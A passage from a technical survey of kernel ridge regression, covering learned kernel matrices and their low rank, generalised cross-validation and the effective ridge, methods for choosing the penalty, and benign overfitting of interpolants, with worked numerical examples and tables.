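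(1/n) Σ (y_i − f(Ux_i))² + λ‖f‖²

over both f and U, with no penalty on U at all.

For a Gaussian kernel, ln k(Ux, Ux′) is linear in the d(d + 1)/2 free entries of UᵀU. With d = 50 inputs that is 1,275 parameters, so a pseudodimension bound like the one above is useless until n is well into the thousands.

Minimising the objective over f gives J_n(U) = λyᵀ(K_U + nλI)⁻¹y, where K_U is the kernel matrix of the transformed inputs. Let J(U) be the same quantity with unlimited data. Chen and colleagues prove that, at fixed λ, the largest difference between J_n and J over all matrices U goes to zero as n grows. They prove the same for the gradients of J_n and J with respect to UᵀU.

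The set of all matrices is unbounded, so the proof treats moderate and very large U separately. For moderate U, the law of large numbers and a compactness argument suffice. For very large U, it uses the inequality

J(U) ≥ E y² − (1/λ)·E[y y′ k(Ux, Ux′)],

where (x′, y′) is an independent example. If the inputs have a continuous distribution, two independent inputs never coincide, so a large U drives the kernel value to zero and J(U) up to E y². In a finite sample each example is also paired with itself, and those n pairs keep their kernel value of 1. This is the narrowing kernel again. In the limit, J_n lies below J by about E y²/(1 + nλ), which is a quarter of E y² with 300 examples and λ = 0.01. If λ falls like 1/n, this difference never vanishes, so uniform convergence needs nλ to grow.

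With discrete inputs, by contrast, narrowing the kernel can be harmless. In the two-point example with λ = ¼ and unlimited data, the objective is 1.188 at k(0, 1) = ½ and falls to 1.167 as the kernel narrows and k(0, 1) goes to zero, whereas E y² is 1.5. No finite bandwidth attains the minimum. Narrowing does no harm here because the data contain many labels at each input, so the model learns two separate means. Li and Ruan show that whenever the inputs have a discrete part, the problem splits into separate smaller ones in this limit.

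### Why the fitted matrix has low rank

Suppose the mean of y depends on x only through the projection of x onto a subspace, and call the smallest such subspace the relevant one. Chen and colleagues prove that, with probability approaching 1, every global minimiser of J_n has a matrix U whose rank is at most the dimension of the relevant subspace. If λ is also below some threshold, the rank equals that dimension, and the directions that U keeps converge to the relevant ones.

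The proof rests on how fast the objective grows when U picks up an irrelevant direction. Take a U that ignores all irrelevant directions, let f be its best function with unlimited data, and let v be an irrelevant unit vector. Add t·vvᵀ to UᵀU. For the kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²), this multiplies each kernel value by exp(−t(v·(x − x′))²). For small t, the objective then rises at the rate

(1/λ)·E[r r′ k(Ux, Ux′)]·E[(v·(x − x′))²],

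where r = y − f(Ux) is the residual at one example and r′ the residual at another. The expectation splits into two factors because the irrelevant part of the input is independent of the relevant part. Since f is optimal, the average of r·k(Ux, ·) equals λf, so the first expectation is λ²‖f‖². The rate is therefore

2λ‖f‖²·Var(v·x),

which is positive unless f is zero. So the ordinary penalty on f is what makes irrelevant directions costly.

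In the two-point example, we can attach an irrelevant coin flip, 0 or 1, to each input. The penalty term λ‖f‖² is 0.109 and the variance of the coin is ¼, so the objective rises by 0.055 per unit of t.

Linear growth matters because t can't be negative. Sampling error tilts the objective slightly, but the minimum stays at exactly t = 0 as long as the slope there is positive. If the objective grew like t², any small downward tilt would move the minimum to a small positive t, and U would have full rank. The lasso sets coefficients to exactly zero for the same reason.

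The general argument also needs the gradients to converge. For large n, a minimiser of J_n lies near a minimiser of J, where the sample slope is positive in every irrelevant direction. At any minimiser of J_n, the slope must also be zero along each direction that U uses, because t could move either way. The rank of U therefore cannot exceed the dimension of the relevant subspace. Otherwise, U would use some direction orthogonal to that subspace, where the slope would be both zero and positive.

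### Experiments with a learned matrix

Chen and colleagues tested this with 300 examples and 50 independent Gaussian inputs. The target was

0.1(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)³ + tanh(x₁ + x₃ + x₅),

which depends on two directions, and the noise had standard deviation 0.1. They minimised J_n by gradient descent on UᵀU, starting from a small multiple of the identity. For many values of λ, the fitted matrix had rank 2 or less in most trials.

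The fitted matrix also had low rank for three other targets and for correlated inputs. It had low rank even with inputs of 0 and 1, which the theorem excludes. When the labels were pure noise, it had full rank over a wide range of λ. The slope formula accounts for this, since f is zero with unlimited data and nothing penalises irrelevant directions.

Gradient descent on U itself would not show the effect. A small entry u in U contributes only u² to UᵀU, so the growth is quadratic in U, and the algorithm approaches low rank without reaching it in finitely many steps.

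The task was to tell 0 from 8 in photographs of house numbers, with 9,993 training images and 3,072 inputs per image. Kernel ridge regression with a tuned bandwidth misclassified 12.0% of the test images, and the learned matrix cut this to 7.2%. With a fifth of the training data, the learned matrix cut the error from 20% to 11%. Keeping only the top five directions of U and refitting f still gave an error of 9.4%.

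One of the best solutions used λ = 10⁻⁷, so nλ was 0.001. At that penalty, infinitely narrow spikes would reduce the objective to 0.1% of the mean squared label. We can conclude little about a fit in this range from a theorem about large n at fixed λ, so the evidence that the fit generalises comes from the test images.

### Penalised objectives and training losses

The convergence theorem compares J_n(U) with J(U), and both include a penalty as well as a loss. In the two-point example with unlimited data, the objective is 1.188 and the expected loss is 1.078. The difference is the penalty term, 0.109. Because the size of the penalty depends on U, the matrix with the lowest objective need not have the lowest expected loss, even with unlimited data.

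With λ fixed, one further step gives a result for the training loss. The minimised objective is a concave function of λ, and its derivative with respect to λ is ‖f̂‖². When concave functions converge to a smooth limit, their derivatives converge too. So if J_n(U) converges to J(U) at every penalty, the penalty term also converges, and subtracting it shows that the training loss for a given U tends to the expected loss of the function that unlimited data would give. This argument gives no rate of convergence. Chen and colleagues list as an open question a bound on the expected loss that depends on the number of relevant directions and not on d.

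### Guarantees with rates

*Enhanced Feature Learning via Regularisation* (Follain and Bach, 2024) does obtain a rate, but for a different model. The predictor is a constant plus an average of functions g(w·x), each acting on one projection of the input, and the algorithm learns the projections w. The kernel for each projection is min(|a|, |b|) when the projected values a and b have the same sign, and zero otherwise.

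Multiplying every w by c multiplies this kernel by c. The minimised objective has the form λyᵀ(cK + nλI)⁻¹y, up to a factor of ½ and centring of the labels. If K is invertible, this expression tends to zero as c grows, for any labels and any sample size. The objective therefore also penalises the average size of the w. Gaussian kernels do not need this penalty, because k(x,x) stays at 1 whatever U is.

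The theorem bounds the gap between the expected loss of the penalised minimiser and the lowest expected loss in the function space. Up to logarithmic factors, this gap is at most of order √(d/n) or n^(−1/6), whichever is smaller. The loss must be convex and Lipschitz, and some function in the space must attain the lowest expected loss. The theorem also requires 1 + √‖x‖ to be sub-Gaussian, which holds if the inputs are bounded or have sub-Gaussian coordinates. It covers squared loss only if both inputs and labels are bounded.

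The proof bounds the uniform deviation over a ball, using Gaussian multipliers in place of random signs. Bounds for multiple kernel learning do not apply directly, because the learned weights are inside the kernel. The constants are large. With 10 inputs, ‖x‖ at most 1, and a loss slope and target norm of 1, it takes about 750 million examples for the √(d/n) term alone to fall to 0.1.

He, He and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Analysis of Kernel Ridgeless Regression with Asymmetric Kernel Learning*, control a learned kernel without any penalty. Each kernel bump has its own bandwidth for every input coordinate. The centres of the bumps are a small subset of the data, and the algorithm learns the bandwidths from the remaining examples. They attribute good generalisation to the small number of centres.

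### Stationary points and local minima

J_n is not convex in U, so gradient descent may stop at a point that is not a global minimum. In *Taming Nonconvexity in Kernel Feature Selection*, Ruan, Liu and Jordan (2021) study a restricted model that only learns a weight for each input coordinate. Their results cover every stationary point, meaning every point where gradient descent can stop. They prove that the sample gradient is uniformly close to its population version when n is much larger than the logarithm of the number of inputs. With suitable penalties, every stationary point then leaves out the noise inputs. With a Laplace kernel, it also keeps inputs that affect the label on their own, and some that act through interactions, if the signal is strong enough.

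The Gaussian kernel lacks the second guarantee. Suppose y has mean zero and all weights start at zero. For the Gaussian kernel, the objective changes with the weight on input j at the rate

(1/λ)·E[y y′(x_j − x′_j)²] = −2·Cov(y, x_j)²/λ,

so only a linear relation lowers it. For the Laplace kernel, |x_j − x′_j| replaces the square. Let x_j be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let y be ⅓ at the two ends and −⅔ in the middle. The Gaussian rate is zero, and gradient descent never starts to use this input. The Laplace rate is −0.049/λ.

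*A Compositional Kernel Model for Feature Learning* (Ruan, Liu and Jordan, 2025) analyses the same weighted model with unlimited data. Under the Laplace kernel too, an input that matters only in combination with others can have a zero slope until those others have nonzero weights.

| Result | Conditions on the data | Solutions covered | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Continuous inputs with finite eighth moment, labels with finite variance, irrelevant directions independent of relevant ones | Global minimisers | n → ∞, with λ and d fixed |
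| Follain and Bach | 1 + √‖x‖ sub-Gaussian, best function in the space | Global minimisers | Any n, with an explicit rate |
| Ruan and colleagues, 2021 | Signal large compared with the penalties | All stationary points | n much larger than log d |
| Ruan and colleagues, 2025 | Irrelevant inputs independent of relevant ones, and Gaussian for the result on stationary points | Global minimisers and some stationary points | Unlimited data |

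For the full matrix model, Chen and colleagues show that the independence condition on irrelevant directions need only hold after some invertible linear change of the inputs. This weaker condition covers Gaussian inputs with any nondegenerate covariance.

Even when only a single bandwidth is learned, the objective can have several local minima. Li and Ruan construct one-dimensional data in which the inputs form clusters of very different widths and the target varies on the scale of each cluster. With unlimited data, the objective has several local minima, at scales that correspond to the cluster widths. Gradient descent on the same sample can therefore return a wide kernel from one starting point and a narrow one from another.

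## Correcting the training loss with generalised cross-validation

The correction 2σ²·df(λ)/n requires the noise variance and accounts only for new labels at the training inputs. Leave-one-out cross-validation avoids both limitations. It fits the model n times, leaving out a different example each time, and averages the squared errors on the omitted examples. For kernel ridge regression, a single fit gives all n errors.

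### One fit instead of n

Let f̂₋ᵢ minimise the penalised objective with the ith squared error deleted and everything else unchanged, including the factor 1/n. Suppose we restore the ith example with the label f̂₋ᵢ(x_i) instead of y_i. Since f̂₋ᵢ fits this label exactly, its restored squared error is zero, and no other function can have a lower one. Therefore f̂₋ᵢ is also the fit to all n examples with that one label changed.

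Fitted values are linear in the labels, with weights given by S. Changing the ith label from y_i to f̂₋ᵢ(x_i) therefore moves the fitted value at x_i by S_ii times the change:

f̂₋ᵢ(x_i) = f̂(x_i) + S_ii·(f̂₋ᵢ(x_i) − y_i).

Rearranging gives

y_i − f̂₋ᵢ(x_i) = (y_i − f̂(x_i))/(1 − S_ii).

Each leave-one-out error is the training error divided by 1 − S_ii, and the leave-one-out estimate is the average of the squares.

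In the two-point example, S_ii is 0.625 at both inputs and the training errors are 0.625 and 0.125. Dividing these errors by 1 − S_ii = 0.375 gives leave-one-out errors of 1.667 and 0.333. Refitting without the example (0, 2) confirms the first. With only the label of 1 remaining, the model predicts 0.333 at input 0, which is 1.667 below the label of 2. The leave-one-out estimate is the mean of the squared leave-one-out errors, 1.444, and the expected loss of the original fit is 1.453.

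The agreement is luck, since the estimate ranges from 0.56 to 4.11 over the four noise patterns, while the expected loss ranges from 1.08 to 1.83. The estimate averages 1.67 and the expected loss averages 1.48. The estimate is higher on average because each leave-one-out fit uses only one example. In general, the estimate's mean equals the expected loss of a model fitted to n − 1 independent examples. The missing example matters a lot at n = 2 and very little at n = 1,000.

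### Averaging the diagonal

Generalised cross-validation (GCV), which Craven and Wahba introduced in 1978, replaces each S_ii with the average of them all, df(λ)/n:

GCV = training loss/(1 − df(λ)/n)².

When df(λ) is small relative to n, the generalised cross-validation score is close to the training loss times 1 + 2·df(λ)/n. This is the earlier correction with σ² replaced by the training loss.

In the 100-point example of pure noise at λ = 0.01, the average GCV is 0.789σ²/(1 − 0.142)² ≈ 1.072σ², compared with a true loss on fresh labels of 1.074σ². At λ = 0.001, the average GCV is 1.230σ² and the true loss is 1.240σ². At λ = 0.0001, where the model uses 78 of its 100 degrees of freedom, the average GCV is 1.55σ² and the true loss is 1.64σ².

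These are averages over the noise. In a single sample with Gaussian noise, GCV at λ = 0.01 has a standard deviation of about 0.16σ², mostly because the average squared noise varies.

GCV also corrects for the spikes that a Gaussian kernel produces as its bandwidth shrinks. Every S_ii then tends to 1/(1 + nλ), so dividing by (1 − S_ii)² cancels the factor (nλ/(1 + nλ))² in the training loss. This leaves the mean squared label, which is the expected loss of the spikes.

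Averaging the diagonal of S makes GCV inaccurate when some examples have far more influence on their own fitted values than others. Suppose 90 of 100 inputs coincide and the other 10 lie far from everything, with k(x,x) = 1 and λ = 0.01. The labels are noise-free, equal to zero at the shared input and with mean square G² at the isolated ones. S_ii is 0.011 for the shared inputs and 0.5 for the isolated ones. The error at each isolated training input is half what it would be if that input were left out, so the training loss is 0.025G². If a tenth of new inputs are also isolated, the expected loss is 0.1G². Leave-one-out gives 0.1G², but GCV gives only 0.028G² because it applies the same correction to all 100 points.

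### The effective ridge

To see when the diagonal is nearly constant, write 1 − S_ii in terms of the other n − 1 examples. Since I − S = nλ(K + nλI)⁻¹, the formula for inverting a matrix in blocks gives

1 − S_ii = nλ/(nλ + q_i), where q_i = k(x_i,x_i) − k_iᵀ(K₋ᵢ + nλI)⁻¹k_i.

Here K₋ᵢ is the kernel matrix of the other examples and k_i holds their kernel values with x_i. In Gaussian process regression, q_i is the variance that remains in the function's value at x_i after observing the other examples. It is small where the data are dense and close to k(x,x) where they are sparse.

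If q_i is about q at every input, then 1 − S_ii is about λ/(λ + q/n). The effective ridge is ϑ = λ + q/n, so each training error is about λ/ϑ times the leave-one-out error at the same input.

The eigenvalues determine q. Averaged over inputs, k(x,x) is Σ μ_j, and direction j contributes μ_j to it. The other examples account for a fraction μ_j/(μ_j + ϑ) of that contribution, the learnability of direction j. What remains is q = Σ μ_jϑ/(μ_j + ϑ), and so

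ϑ = λ + (ϑ/n)·Σ μ_j/(μ_j + ϑ).

This equation has one positive solution. Jacot, Spadaro and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel Alignment Risk Estimator*, call it the signal capture threshold and show that it lies between λ and λ + Σμ_j/n.

Squaring the relation between training and leave-one-out errors, and averaging over the examples, gives

expected loss ≈ (ϑ/λ)² × training loss.

Jacot and colleagues derive this relation by a longer route, from the eigenvalues of random matrices, and find it surprising that the ratio does not depend on the target. Simon and colleagues state the same ratio, quoting earlier work by Canatar and others. The ratio depends only on the kernel, the input distribution, n and λ, not on the target or the noise.

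The sample supplies an estimate of it, since λ/ϑ is approximately 1 − df(λ)/n. GCV is therefore the training loss multiplied by an estimate of (ϑ/λ)². The kernel alignment risk estimator of Jacot and colleagues is

(1/n)·yᵀ(K/n + λI)⁻²y / [(1/n)·tr (K/n + λI)⁻¹]².

Its numerator is the training loss divided by λ², and its denominator is (1 − df(λ)/n)²/λ², so it is GCV under another name.

The same theory gives the expected loss itself:

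expected loss ≈ [σ² + Σ (ϑ/(μ_j + ϑ))²·v_j²] / [1 − (1/n)·Σ (μ_j/(μ_j + ϑ))²],

where v_j is the target's coefficient on direction j. The table applies the formulas to 100 random inputs, pure noise and a kernel operator with eigenvalues 1/j². It differs from the 100-point example, where those values belonged to the sample matrix K/n.

| λ | ϑ | (ϑ/λ)² | Training loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
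| 1 | 1.011 | 1.02 | 0.982σ² | 1.003σ² |
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 1.09 | 0.933σ² | 1.020σ² |
| 0.01 | 0.0116 | 1.35 | 0.792σ² | 1.073σ² |
| 0.001 | 0.00163 | 2.64 | 0.467σ² | 1.234σ² |
| 0.0001 | 0.00042 | 17.6 | 0.091σ² | 1.609σ² |

As λ goes to zero, ϑ falls to a floor of 0.00024, which Simon and colleagues use to separate two regimes. When λ is far above this floor, ϑ is close to λ and the training loss is close to the expected loss. When λ is far below it, the data limit the fit, and lowering λ further drives the training loss to zero while the expected loss levels off, here at 1.99σ².

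They suggest this explains why a neural network stopped early in training has a test error that hardly depends on the sample size. Training time plays the role of 1/λ. In their experiment with kernel regression on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, the error curves for different n overlapped at first and separated at about the time 1/ϑ₀, where ϑ₀ is the floor for that n.

In the 100-point example with a target of mean square σ² along the tenth eigenvector, GCV averages 1.41σ² at λ = 0.01, while the loss on fresh labels at the training inputs is 1.32σ². With random inputs and the matching eigenfunction as target, the formula gives an expected loss of 1.38σ². Much of GCV's apparent overshoot is therefore the extra bias at new inputs, which the fixed-input correction leaves out.

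### Noise and missing signal

GCV needs no estimate of σ² because the ratio between training loss and expected loss is the same for noise and for signal the model fails to learn. In the formula for the expected loss, a target component with an eigenvalue far below ϑ adds v_j² to the numerator, as noise of that variance would.

For any regression problem with noisy labels, Wei and colleagues construct a sequence of noise-free problems with increasingly complex targets, whose ridge fits converge to the noisy problem's fit at every penalty. No procedure could distinguish the limit of this sequence from the noisy problem. So a GCV value of 1.2 estimates the expected loss, but we can't tell from it how much of that loss a better kernel could remove.

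### When GCV is close to the expected loss

Misiakiewicz and Saeed prove that, with high probability, the ratio of GCV to the expected loss is close to 1 for every penalty λ in a range from zero up to a power of n. Because the guarantee concerns the ratio, it remains informative when the expected loss is very small. It holds for all these penalties at once, so it covers the one that minimises GCV. The expected loss at that penalty exceeds the loss at the best penalty by at most a similar small fraction.

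The conditions concern the eigenfunctions. The proof splits these into the first m and the rest, and the user doesn't need to know m.

- A combination of the first m eigenfunctions must rarely take values far above its typical size, and sums of their squares and products must be nearly the same at most inputs. Polynomials of low degree in Gaussian inputs qualify, although their tails are heavier than Gaussian.
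- The remaining eigenfunctions must together add nearly the same constant to every diagonal entry of K and almost nothing off the diagonal. This requires their eigenvalues to add up to much more than n times the largest of them.
- The part of the target along the remaining eigenfunctions must not have heavy tails. It then behaves like extra noise. The label noise itself must be sub-Gaussian.

The 90 coinciding inputs and 10 isolated ones break the second condition, because the eigenfunctions for the isolated region add 1 to each of ten diagonal entries and nothing to the others.

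The theorem covers values of λ down to zero only if the remaining eigenvalues also have a large enough sum. Eigenvalues of 1/j² don't meet this condition. Those beyond the mth add up to about 1/m, which is about m times the largest of them, so m would have to be many times n, and the sum would then be tiny. In such cases the theorem covers only penalties above some positive value.

Misiakiewicz and Saeed bound the relative error of GCV for kernels that depend on the inner product of inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions. The error is at most of order √(d^(ℓ−1)/n) + √(n/d^(ℓ+1)), up to logarithms, where n is the number of examples and ℓ is the whole number closest to ln n/ln d. With d = 100 and n = 10,000, this is 0.2 before constants, so the theorem alone does not guarantee that GCV is accurate to within a few percent at that size.

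Other proofs use different assumptions. Jacot and colleagues treat the function values at the training inputs as jointly Gaussian, and their error terms are small only when λ√n is large compared with Σμ_j. Wei and colleagues assume that a standard law for the eigenvalues of random matrices holds for the kernel being used. Their bound on the difference between GCV and the expected loss is of order 1/(λ√n) when the labels are scaled to have mean square at most 1 and the kernel to have mean diagonal at most 1. At λ = 0.01 this falls below 0.1 only after a million examples, but in experiments GCV is accurate with far fewer.

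### Tests on real data

Jacot and colleagues tested GCV in 2020 on 2,000 images of the digits 7 and 9 from MNIST and on 1,000 examples from a Higgs particle data set with 31 features. GCV closely tracked the expected loss, measured on 1,000 further examples, for Gaussian, Laplace and other kernels over many bandwidths and penalties. With only 100 or 500 images, it was still right on average, though estimates from single samples varied more.

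Wei and colleagues used much larger kernels in 2022, with the same five combinations of network and images as in their study of fitted norms. Four of the networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a large image collection, and one had random weights.

More than 90% of the GCV predictions were within 0.09 of the measured loss, in both absolute and relative terms. The predictions were nearly perfect at large nλ and slightly less accurate at small nλ. They remained accurate even where the training loss was far below the expected loss.

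| Images | Network | Correlation with measured loss, GCV | Correlation, eigenvalues only | Measured exponent | Exponent from GCV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | ResNet-18, random weights | 0.996 | 0.080 | 0.166 | 0.192 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.162 | 0.182 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | 0.996 | 0.846 | 0.124 | 0.124 |
| Flowers-102 | ResNet-50 | 0.999 | 0.665 | n/a | n/a |
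| Food-101 | ResNet-101 | 0.979 | 0.718 | 0.099 | 0.085 |

The exponents describe how fast the loss falls with n when the penalty is tuned at each size, so 0.124 means the loss falls like n^(−0.124). The eigenvalues-only column refers to a formula that uses the eigenvalues of K and two constants, one for signal strength and one for noise. Wei and colleagues fitted both constants to the measured losses, which gave the formula an advantage, but GCV still did better on every data set.

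The eigenvalues alone can't predict the expected loss because they don't show where the target lies. On CIFAR-100, training the network beforehand made the eigenvalues fall more slowly, which raises df(λ) and would by itself increase the expected loss. But it also moved much more of the target onto the directions with large eigenvalues, and the exponent rose from 0.014 to 0.124. GCV accounts for this because it is computed from the training loss, which depends on where the target lies.

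Two later papers test the formula for the expected loss, not GCV. In *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) predict the loss at each sample size without building a kernel matrix. They approximate the eigenfunctions by products of Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal for Gaussian data, along the principal directions of the inputs. Each eigenvalue is a product of variances along those directions, times a constant set by the kernel and the polynomial's degree. For a Gaussian kernel, raising the polynomial's degree by one in a direction with variance γ multiplies the eigenvalue by γ/h².

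Given the target's coefficients on these polynomials, the formula predicted the loss well on ImageNet and on CIFAR-5m and SVHN, two sets of small photographs. The approximation fails when the bandwidth is too narrow. For sharply peaked kernels, such as the Laplace kernel, it also fails when the data have few effective dimensions. It was less accurate on simple data, such as MNIST and tabular datasets, whose coordinates look less Gaussian than those of complex photographs.

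Kamisoyama, Nagano and Terashi (2026), in *Double Descent in Quantum Kernel Ridge Regression*, prove a formula of this type for kernels computed on a quantum computer by encoding each input as a quantum state and measuring the overlap of two states. The proof applies when n and the number of features are both large, but the formula closely matched measured test errors with 3 and 5 qubits, where the kernel has at most 64 and 1,024 features respectively.

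### Choosing the penalty

Minimising the training loss over λ always selects the smallest candidate. The residual along each eigenvector of K/n, with eigenvalue μ_j, is the label vector's component in that direction times λ/(μ_j + λ). This factor rises with λ, so the training loss does too. Minimising the penalised objective over λ as well also selects the smallest candidate, since raising λ raises the objective of every nonzero function.

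The next table uses the 100-point example with the target along the tenth eigenvector. All figures are averages over the noise, in units of σ².

| λ | Training loss | GCV | Loss on fresh labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.962 | 2.005 | 1.983 |
| 0.1 | 1.759 | 1.923 | 1.846 |
| 0.01 | 1.039 | 1.412 | 1.324 |
| 0.001 | 0.458 | 1.253 | 1.249 |
| 0.0001 | 0.073 | 1.554 | 1.639 |

On a finer grid, the average GCV is lowest near λ = 0.0021, where the loss on fresh labels is 1.196. The lowest possible loss is 1.191, near λ = 0.0028. A fine grid adds little computation, because after one eigendecomposition of K, which takes on the order of n³ steps, each further value of λ takes only about n steps.

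A held-out set is the simplest alternative. The user fits the model on part of the data for each λ, measures the loss on the rest and keeps the λ with the lowest loss. This method needs no condition on the eigenfunctions, and in the example with isolated inputs the held-out loss would be correct on average. Like GCV, it needs new examples to resemble the old ones. It also needs the two parts of the data to be independent, because a held-out example that shares noise with its neighbours in the fitted part is not a fair test.

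Holding out 20 of 100 examples gives a noisy estimate of the expected loss. The average squared noise over those 20 alone has a standard deviation of 0.32σ², although most of that cancels when two penalties are compared. The fit also has only 80 examples. If the best λ falls like n^(−2/3), as it does for eigenvalues 1/j² and a target in the function space, the best penalty for 100 examples is about 14% lower than the one for 80. Refitting on all 100 examples with c = nλ fixed lowers λ by 20%, and either reduction is close enough in practice.

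Four-fold cross-validation uses every example for both fitting and validation, but requires four fits. Jacot and colleagues compared it with GCV on 200 MNIST images. Both methods found the bandwidth and penalty with the lowest expected loss. Another common criterion, the likelihood of the labels under a Gaussian process, favoured penalties that were too large.

### Stopping at the noise level

When σ² is known, one can start with a heavy penalty, lower it step by step, and stop when the training loss reaches σ², which is the average training loss of the target function itself. The same rule can be used to stop gradient descent. This saves computation because the fits with lighter penalties or longer training are not needed.

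The rule lowers the penalty until the training loss falls to σ². For pure noise, the average training loss is below σ² at every penalty, so the rule correctly stops at once. With the target along the tenth eigenvector, it stops at λ ≈ 0.009, where the loss on fresh labels is 1.30σ². The best penalty gives 1.19σ², with a training loss of only 0.68σ², because even a good fit follows some of the noise. The rule therefore leaves too much bias. When it stops, the squared bias must equal σ²(2·df(λ) − tr S²)/n, the amount by which fitting lowers the noise part of the training loss.

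The rule remains unreliable with larger samples. With 10,000 examples, the average of the squared noise has a standard deviation of 0.014σ². In a sample where this average is one standard deviation low, the training loss reaches σ² while the squared bias is still above 0.014σ². By comparison, the best λ in the earlier case with eigenvalues 1/j² and a target of norm 1 kept the whole excess risk below 0.0055σ². An error of 1% in the assumed noise variance has a similar effect. GCV avoids this problem because an unusually high or low noise average shifts its curve by nearly the same amount at every reasonable λ.

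### The score of the winner

When the model with the lowest corrected training loss is chosen from many candidates, that loss is on average lower than the model's expected loss. The same is true of other loss estimates, and the error grows with the number of unrelated candidates.

Suppose a user compares 1,000 kernels on 200 held-out examples. Each fitted function differs from the target by 0.3σ in root mean square, so every expected loss is 1.09σ². The cross term between the held-out noise and these differences has a standard deviation of 2 × 0.3σ²/√200 ≈ 0.042σ². If the differences are unrelated from kernel to kernel, the lowest of the 1,000 estimates is too low by about 3.2 standard deviations on average, or 0.14σ². The selected kernel then appears to have a loss of 0.95σ², which no predictor can achieve because it is below the noise variance σ².

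Searching over λ alone is much safer than searching over kernels. Fits at neighbouring penalties are nearly the same function, so the errors in their GCV estimates are strongly correlated, and taking the minimum biases the estimate downward only slightly. The theorem of Misiakiewicz and Saeed covers a search over λ but not a search over kernels.

With a rich enough family of kernels, GCV fails to estimate the expected loss. For the kernel built from coin-flip labels in the last section, which uses only about one degree of freedom, GCV is 0.0001, while the loss on fresh labels is 1.98. The leave-one-out errors are just as misleading, because the omitted label was already used to choose the kernel.

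Leave-one-out accounts for the choice of kernel only if that choice is repeated without each example in turn, which the shortcut formula does not do. The practical remedy is to measure the selected model's loss once, on a separate sample not used in the search. With 200 examples and Gaussian noise of variance σ², the measured loss has a standard error of about 0.1σ² but no downward bias.

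## Little or no penalty: when the training loss is near zero

With distinct inputs, a Gaussian kernel model at λ = 0 fits every label, so its training loss is zero whether the labels are exact, noisy or random. This fit is called the minimum-norm interpolant because it has the smallest norm of all the functions that fit the data exactly. The training loss alone therefore gives no information about the labels, but GCV still has a limit as the penalty goes to zero, and that limit can estimate the expected loss.

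A small change to a kernel shows how far the expected loss can vary while the training loss stays at zero. Adding a spike of height τ to any kernel k raises k(x, x) by τ and leaves k(x, x′) unchanged for x ≠ x′. (A very narrow Gaussian of height τ has almost the same effect.) The kernel matrix becomes K + τI, so the interpolant has coefficients α = (K + τI)⁻¹y. At a new input the spikes add nothing, so the prediction is Σ α_i k(x, x_i), which is exactly the ridge fit for the original kernel with nλ = τ.

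In the earlier example with 100 random inputs, pure noise and eigenvalues 1/j², a spike of height 1 therefore cuts the interpolant's expected loss from 1.99σ² to 1.07σ². Other interpolants do much worse. *Optimistic Rates* gives the limiting expected loss for Gaussian inputs with d equal eigenvalues, where d exceeds the number of examples n. Noise contributes σ²d/(d − n) to that loss, which is 11σ² for 1,000 examples in 1,100 dimensions.

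*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) describes standard terms for these outcomes as n grows. Overfitting is benign if the excess risk goes to zero, tempered if it settles at a positive constant, and catastrophic if it grows without limit.

### A flat tail acts as a penalty

Most kernels have no explicit spike, but a long tail of small, nearly equal eigenvalues has the same effect. We call the first m eigenfunctions the head and the rest the tail, and write f = f_h + f_t for the two parts of a function, so that ‖f‖² = ‖f_h‖² + ‖f_t‖². Once we have chosen f_h, f_t has to fit the residuals z_i = y_i − f_h(x_i) exactly. The smallest ‖f_t‖² that allows this is zᵀK_t⁻¹z, where K_t is the kernel matrix of the tail.

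Now suppose K_t is close to T·I, where T = Σ_{j>m} μ_j is the sum of the tail eigenvalues. The extra squared norm is then ‖z‖²/T, and the interpolant picks the f_h that minimises

‖f_h‖² + (1/T) Σ (y_i − f_h(x_i))².

Multiplying by T/n gives the penalised objective with λ = T/n. The head is therefore a ridge fit, even with no explicit penalty, and the tail fits the residuals.

K_t is close to T·I when many tail directions have similar eigenvalues. If the eigenfunctions behave like independent variables, an off-diagonal entry of K_t has a typical size of √(Σ_{j>m} μ_j²), which equals T/√R_m, where

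R_m = (Σ_{j>m} μ_j)² / Σ_{j>m} μ_j².

R_m is the rank of the tail, which equals p when the tail has p equal eigenvalues and is smaller when they are unequal. An n×n matrix with random entries of size T/√R_m has eigenvalues of up to about 2T√(n/R_m), which is much smaller than T only if R_m is much larger than n.

The rank also determines how much the stored noise affects predictions. If the head has fitted the target, the coefficients are about ε_i/T, and the tail part of the prediction at a new input has a mean square of about nσ²/T² × T²/R_m = σ²n/R_m. The m head directions add the usual least-squares variance of about σ²m/n.

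Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, prove that these two terms are the right ones. They choose the smallest m for which

r_m = (Σ_{j>m} μ_j)/μ_{m+1} ≥ bn,

where b is a constant above 1, so that no single tail direction stands out from T·I. With this m, the excess risk due to noise is between two constant multiples of

σ²(m/n + n/R_m).

If m is a sizeable share of n, the excess risk stays above a constant multiple of σ². For the bias to be small as well, the sum of all eigenvalues must be small compared with n·μ_1. The theorem assumes that the features, once scaled to unit variance, are independent and sub-Gaussian.

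*Optimistic Rates* uses an example that fits this description, with 600 training samples, one direction with eigenvalue 1 that carries the whole signal, and 12,000 directions with eigenvalue 0.0025. The target has coefficient 1 and the noise variance is 0.5. With m = 1, T is 30, so the tail acts like a penalty of λ = 0.05. The two noise terms are 1/600 and 600/12,000, which add up to 0.052. The effective-ridge formula gives an expected loss of 0.529 for the interpolant, against 0.5 for the best possible predictor and 1.5 for always predicting zero.

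Few fixed sequences of eigenvalues have such a tail. The eigenvalues 1/j² do not, because r_m is only about m, so m would have to be as large as n. The GCV theorem did not cover them at λ = 0 for the same reason. Bartlett and colleagues show that the sequence μ_j = j^(−α)·ln^(−β)(j + 1) is benign only if α = 1 and β > 1, where the sum of the eigenvalues barely converges. Even then, the excess risk falls slowly. With β = 2, both noise terms are of order 1/ln n, so going from 100 to a million examples cuts the excess risk by only a factor of about three.

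Overfitting can be benign for a wider range of eigenvalues when the kernel changes with n. Bartlett and colleagues take eigenvalues that fall exponentially and add a constant ε to the first p of them. Overfitting is then benign if p grows faster than n, pε grows more slowly than n, and pε/n does not become exponentially small.

### Fixed kernels in fixed dimension

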